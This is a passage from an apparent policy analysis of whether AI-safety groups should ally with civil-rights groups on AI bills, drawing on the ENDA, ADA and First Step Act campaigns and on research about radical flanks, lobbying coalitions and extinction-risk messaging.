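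Allies have helped more when a frontier rule had its own bill. Unions and civil-society groups registered support for SB 53 in California, and the ACLU of Colorado supported the whistleblower bill. Even the signers of the letter against the Great American AI Act called the proposals for audit rules and state enforcement legitimate and urged Congress to consider them without preemption. Their example of something states must be able to forbid was a model that helps someone build a bioweapon. But the laws they listed to show what was at stake covered self-driving cars, AI copies of performers and labels for AI content, and they mentioned SB 53 only in describing the other side's case.

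Signing that letter also required little commitment. The Consumer Federation of America signed it, but in the group's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, its AI director, Ben Winters, called the draft's oversight system "weak and convoluted." A safety group that wants help passing audit requirements, rather than stopping preemption, would need to find out which signers want audits.

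Public Citizen, the consumer group that had joined the campaign against Trahan's bill, has gone the furthest. On November 12, 2026, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

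The lawsuit shows that this ally takes the danger seriously, but it may be awkward for safety groups. A group that has told legislators it wants only disclosure and audits now has an ally asking a court to stop the research, and one of the defendants, Anthropic, supported SB 53. If lawmakers come to resent safety groups because of their allies, this lawsuit is a more obvious reason than a bill about hiring software.

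Public Citizen is a consumer group, though, and there are fewer examples of civil-rights organizations supporting frontier rules. The clearest is the ACLU of Colorado's support for the whistleblower bill. The Leadership Conference responded to the federal draft mainly by criticizing it for leaving out civil rights. More of these organizations might support frontier rules if safety advocates endorsed discrimination bills, but Public Citizen did so without that endorsement.

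## What other movements and lobbying research show

Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law yet, so it's too early to judge how the alliance over AI will turn out. But in three older American campaigns that have since ended, advocates had to decide whether to accept a narrower bill that left out something their allies wanted. The comparison is inexact because those disputes were about what a shared bill should contain, while a safety group considering a bill like California's AB 1018 is responding to someone else's bill.

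### The gay-rights split of 2007

The Employment Non-Discrimination Act (ENDA) would have banned job discrimination against gay, lesbian and bisexual people nationwide. Early versions left out transgender people. Goldberg, Hittson and Hu (2014), in *The Employment Non-Discrimination Act*, describe how transgender advocates spent ten years persuading gay-rights organizations to insist that the bill cover gender identity. The last important holdout, the Human Rights Campaign (HRC), agreed in August 2004.

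In April 2007 Barney Frank, an openly gay Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a bill that covered both sexual orientation and gender identity. On September 14 Joe Solmonese, president of the Human Rights Campaign (HRC), told a transgender conference that HRC would oppose any bill that wasn't fully inclusive. Thirteen days later Frank, who had concluded that he was short of votes, introduced a version without gender identity.

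HRC then changed its position twice. On October 2 its board said that it couldn't support the new bill but wouldn't encourage members of Congress to vote against it. By the day of the House vote, November 7, a member of Congress had named HRC among the bill's supporters, along with the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, according to the Congressional Record (2007). Meanwhile the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force led a campaign to restore the missing protections. The campaign drew in 400 organizations, according to Women's eNews' *Legislative Bargain Frays Some in LGBT Community* (2007).

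The House passed the narrow bill 235 to 184, with 200 Democrats and 35 Republicans in favor, as Baptist News Global reported. It was the first time either chamber had passed job protections based on sexual orientation. But President George W. Bush had threatened a veto, and HRC had broken a promise to its allies for a bill that had very little chance of becoming law. Grossman (2007), in *The House Passes the Employment Non-Discrimination Act of 2007*, called the vote a limited symbolic victory, and the bill died in the Senate.

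The resentment lasted for years. Donna Rose, the only openly transgender member of HRC's board, resigned in October 2007. In 2014 a later HRC president apologized at the same transgender conference. Yet the alliance survived, on terms set by the people the 2007 bill had left out. Every later version of ENDA covered gender identity, and the Senate passed one 64 to 32 in November 2013. House Speaker John Boehner, a Republican, refused to hold a vote on it.

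Holding the alliance together probably also lost Republican votes. Reed (2014) reports in *Abandoning ENDA* that many Republicans who had supported the narrow bill said they would vote against an inclusive one. The inclusive bill never reached a floor vote in 2009 or 2010, even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House. A narrow bill might have passed in those two years, though 80% of House Republicans had opposed the narrow bill too. Gay workers in many states went without clear protection until 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that the existing ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation and gender identity. Reed had recommended relying on that law six years earlier.

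Frank's choice most resembles the choice over a federal frontier law that would override allies' state laws. It is less relevant to whether to sign a letter on AB 1018, except for what it shows about broken promises. HRC's neutrality angered people largely because HRC had promised opposition less than three weeks earlier. Safety groups have made no promise to the supporters of discrimination bills, so their silence doesn't break one, but an endorsement would come closer to a promise. If a group endorses a bill in April and withdraws its support in September because of an amendment, its allies may well be angrier than if it had never signed.

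ENDA's supporters also once made a trade with opponents, of the general kind that Leicht recommends. In 1996 they counted fifty votes in the Senate, with Vice President Al Gore ready to break a tie. Opponents threatened to block the bill unless the Senate also voted on the Defense of Marriage Act, which defined marriage in federal law as the union of a man and a woman. ENDA's supporters agreed, presumably because job discrimination was already affecting people, while same-sex marriage was still hypothetical. Then one of their senators had to leave on a personal matter, and ENDA lost 50 to 49. The Defense of Marriage Act passed 85 to 14.

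An act with 85 votes would probably have passed eventually without the trade, so supporters may not have given up much. But they had agreed to two separate votes and had no protection if they lost the one they wanted. Advocates who trade preemption for frontier rules would be safer with both in a single bill, so that neither side gets its part unless the other does too.

### Disability groups and the food-handling amendment

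Disability groups successfully took a harder line in 1990. After the Senate passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, Jim Chapman, a Texas Democrat, proposed a House amendment that would have let employers move workers with a contagious disease out of food-handling jobs. Everyone understood that it was about AIDS. Public-health officials said that people don't catch HIV from food, but Chapman based his case on customers' fears, which restaurant owners said could ruin their businesses.

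The House adopted the amendment on May 17 by 199 to 187 and passed the bill five days later by 403 to 20. In June the Senate also told its negotiators to accept the amendment. The disability coalition could have accepted it and won nearly everything it had wanted for decades, but its leaders said they would rather lose the bill than leave out people with AIDS.

Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, proposed instead that the health secretary publish a list of diseases that people can transmit by handling food, and that employers be allowed to reassign a worker only for a disease on the list. On July 11 the Senate rejected an attempt to restore Chapman's wording, then approved Hatch's version 99 to 1. The final bill passed the House 377 to 28 on July 12 and the Senate 91 to 6 on July 13. President George H. W. Bush signed it on July 26, and the health secretary's list has never included HIV.

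The coalition kept its allies and lost nothing, but its bill had 403 votes in the House, far more than it needed, and few members wanted to be responsible for killing it. A frontier bill that needs sixty votes in the Senate has no such margin, so threatening to withdraw support might end it. Disability groups also regarded people with AIDS as their own members, while safety groups have no similar tie to rejected job applicants. Finally, refusing to abandon an ally in your own bill is a smaller commitment than endorsing the ally's separate bill.

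Hatch's solution may be the most useful part of the story. He wrote a test that covered only the stated worry, which was infection. Negotiators could likewise limit preemption to state frontier rules, as in the version that Bullock thought most safety groups could accept.

### The First Step Act

In 2018, civil-rights groups opposed a narrow bill, the House version of the First Step Act. It expanded prison education and job training and let prisoners who took part earn earlier transfer out of prison, but it barely changed sentence lengths. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and dozens of others urged House members to vote no. They wanted sentencing reform, and they objected that the bill relied on a risk-scoring tool that could reproduce racial bias. Other reformers, including the commentator Van Jones and his group #cut50, supported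 the bill as the best available. The House passed it 360 to 59 on May 22.

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also insisted on sentencing reform. The Senate's version shortened some mandatory sentences and let people serving time under old crack-cocaine rules ask for a reduction. It passed 87 to 12 on December 18. The House approved it 358 to 36 two days later, giving the broader bill almost exactly as many votes as the narrow one. President Trump signed it on December 21. By then the ACLU and the Leadership Conference had endorsed it, even though it kept the risk-scoring tool.

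These groups kept their alliance with the other reformers after opposing the House bill, and within seven months both sides were supporting the same law. It's less clear how much the opposition achieved, because Grassley could block any bill in his committee and had wanted sentencing reform for years. He might have held out for it even without a letter from the ACLU.

The case closely resembles the safety groups' fight against the Great American AI Act, in which they also turned down a limited bill in the hope of a better one. But it gives a group thinking of opposing AB 1018 little reason to expect forgiveness from the bill's supporters. Van Jones could forgive the ACLU for saying that a bill did too little for prisoners, because he wanted more for them too, whereas a safety group that opposed AB 1018 would be saying that the bill does too much for people like the dispatcher in Denver.

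### Experiments on radical factions

Psychologists and sociologists have studied a form of blame by association in their research on "radical flanks", factions that are more extreme than the rest of their movement. Researchers disagree about whether a radical flank makes the moderates look reasonable or makes the whole movement look bad.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal-rights groups. One was moderate and was described the same way to everyone. The other group's goals and tactics varied independently. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in blood. The second experiment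 used a similar design with two climate groups and 1,656 people.

Radical tactics by the first group slightly increased support for the moderate group. Average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal-rights experiment, and from 69 to 73 out of 100 in the climate one. Both gains are about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. A radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

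That last result is the most relevant to discrimination bills. The organizations behind AB 1018 write letters, testify and meet with staff. Some senators think their aims go too far, but they use the same tactics as other groups that lobby the legislature. On this evidence, their presence should neither help nor hurt a frontier bill much. A safety group has more reason to think about its connection to people who might vandalize a lab.

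However, Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made people more likely to contrast the groups, because they read about one right after the other. The study also left out two things that matter a great deal in politics. The moderate groups never disowned the radicals, and no opponent tried to convince people that the two were the same, which is what blame by association depends on.

*They're going too far* tested the effect of distancing in an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults. Participants read about a moderate climate group that either endorsed another group or distanced itself from it. The other group's tactics were either moderate or radical. The table shows average support for the moderate group, with higher numbers meaning more support.

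| | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate group endorsed it | 3.84 | 3.96 |
| Moderate group distanced itself | 3.72 | 4.60 |

Distancing raised support for the moderate group by 0.64 when the other group had used radical tactics. That is about a third of a standard deviation, more than twice the effect that Simpson and colleagues found. When the other group had behaved moderately, distancing did not increase support, and people saw the moderate group as less warm than if it had endorsed the other group (4.05 against 4.43). Presumably, people saw nothing to object to in the other group's behavior.

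A safety group that denounced AB 1018 would be in the left-hand column, because its letter would criticize organizations that had only asked for impact assessments. Someone who favors opposition could reply that a state senator may react differently from an Austrian survey respondent, and may find the letter a credible signal even if it seems unfriendly. That's a fair reply, and the experiment can't settle it. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that distancing makes a group more popular regardless of what the other group has done.

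Research on radical tactics is also more mixed than these two experiments suggest. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used extreme protests, such as blocking highways. In five of the six, this reaction also lowered their support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues found no such damage to the wider cause. A review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can help or hurt moderates, and that harm is more likely when violence is involved. The effect seems to depend on whether the public thinks the radicals have crossed a moral line. Colorado's critics mostly complained that its law was expensive and vague, which is not a moral objection.

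Direct evidence on guilt by association between lobbying groups is scarce. A good test would show legislators or their staff the same frontier bill from the same safety group, and vary only whether the group had endorsed, opposed or ignored a discrimination bill. Nobody appears to have run one. It would be fairly cheap, and its results could replace some of the invented numbers in the earlier worked example.

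### When diverse coalitions win

Studies of lobbying come closer to the real setting because they cover actual bills and rules. Most test whether coalitions do better when their members differ. In theory, legislators learn little from a letter signed by ten groups that always agree, but take notice when a business association and an environmental group want the same thing. But dissimilar partners have more trouble agreeing and may risk their reputations by appearing together.

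Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 50 policy issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed on issues that got a lot of public attention, while coalitions of similar groups did better on issues that got little. This may explain why both Leicht and the alliance-builders can point to successes. The proposed ban on state AI laws was a prominent fight, and an unusually wide range of people helped defeat it. The wording of a clause on model evaluations attracts hardly any attention, and a few specialists may handle it better than a broad coalition.

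AI has become a prominent subject, but not every AI bill is prominent. A safety group would need to judge how much attention its own bill will get. Allies that differ from the group should become more valuable as the bill becomes better known.

The unlike allies Junk has in mind are businesses and nonprofits. A safety group and a civil-rights group are both nonprofits that want to regulate technology companies, so a skeptical senator may not be very surprised to see them together. By that standard, Anthropic's support added more diversity to SB 53's coalition than another consumer group would have. Hospitals and banks would be even more unusual partners, but they mostly ignored SB 53. Opposing discrimination bills might win them over, but it's hard to see why they would start lobbying for a frontier bill out of gratitude.

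American studies have found similar results. Geoffrey Lorenz studied several thousand bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from a wide range of interests. The number of supporters mattered much less. Maraam Dwidar studied groups that represent disadvantaged people when federal agencies write rules. According to PoliSciData's summary, joining a coalition did not by itself predict influence, but coalitions with more varied members and more money were more likely to have influence. Robin Phinney's 2017 book *Strange Bedfellows* argues that advocates for the poor, despite having little money, gained influence over welfare policy by working with partners unlike themselves.

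None of this is a strong reason to endorse a discrimination bill. AB 1018 had 57 registered supporters, and one more nonprofit would have added little variety to the list. Safety advocates want variety among the supporters of their own bills, and endorsing a discrimination bill produces that only if its supporters back a safety bill in return. SEIU California supported SB 53 without any such exchange.

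Coalitions also need their members to do some work, and Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they take that as a sign it will win. A safety group with Republican contacts might therefore be more useful to a coalition than its size suggests, and it could lose those contacts by endorsing a bill that conservatives associate with diversity programs.

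The main weakness of all these studies is that nobody assigns groups to coalitions at random. Lobbyists have limited time, so they prefer bills that look likely to pass. A sponsor who weakens a bill will attract more varied supporters and more votes, even if the supporters had no influence on the votes. SB 53, for example, required much less of developers than SB 1047 had, drew more kinds of supporters, and was signed by the governor. A researcher who saw only the list of supporters and the result might credit the coalition for the effect of the amendments.

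### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Civil-rights groups might have a reason to resent safety advocates that is unrelated to letters of support. Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. If that were true, a safety group's ordinary work would damage its allies' cause, and endorsing their bills might be a way to make up for it.

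*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely various outcomes were, how serious they would be, or how capable AI was of causing them.

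The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. The one worrying result was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

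On this evidence, a campaign about frontier risk is unlikely to make voters care less about biased hiring tools, so safety advocates don't owe anyone an endorsement to make up for distracting the public. They can cite this data to civil-rights groups, which should make neutrality a little easier to defend to allies.

But a legislature can pass only so many bills, even if survey respondents can worry about any number of risks. Colorado's whistleblower bill had to wait for repairs to the discrimination act because legislators were short of time, a constraint that headline experiments don't measure. Foundations also have fixed budgets, and reporters covering superintelligence have less time to cover tenant screening. If civil-rights groups feel crowded out, they may be thinking of grants, hearings and news coverage, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't study.
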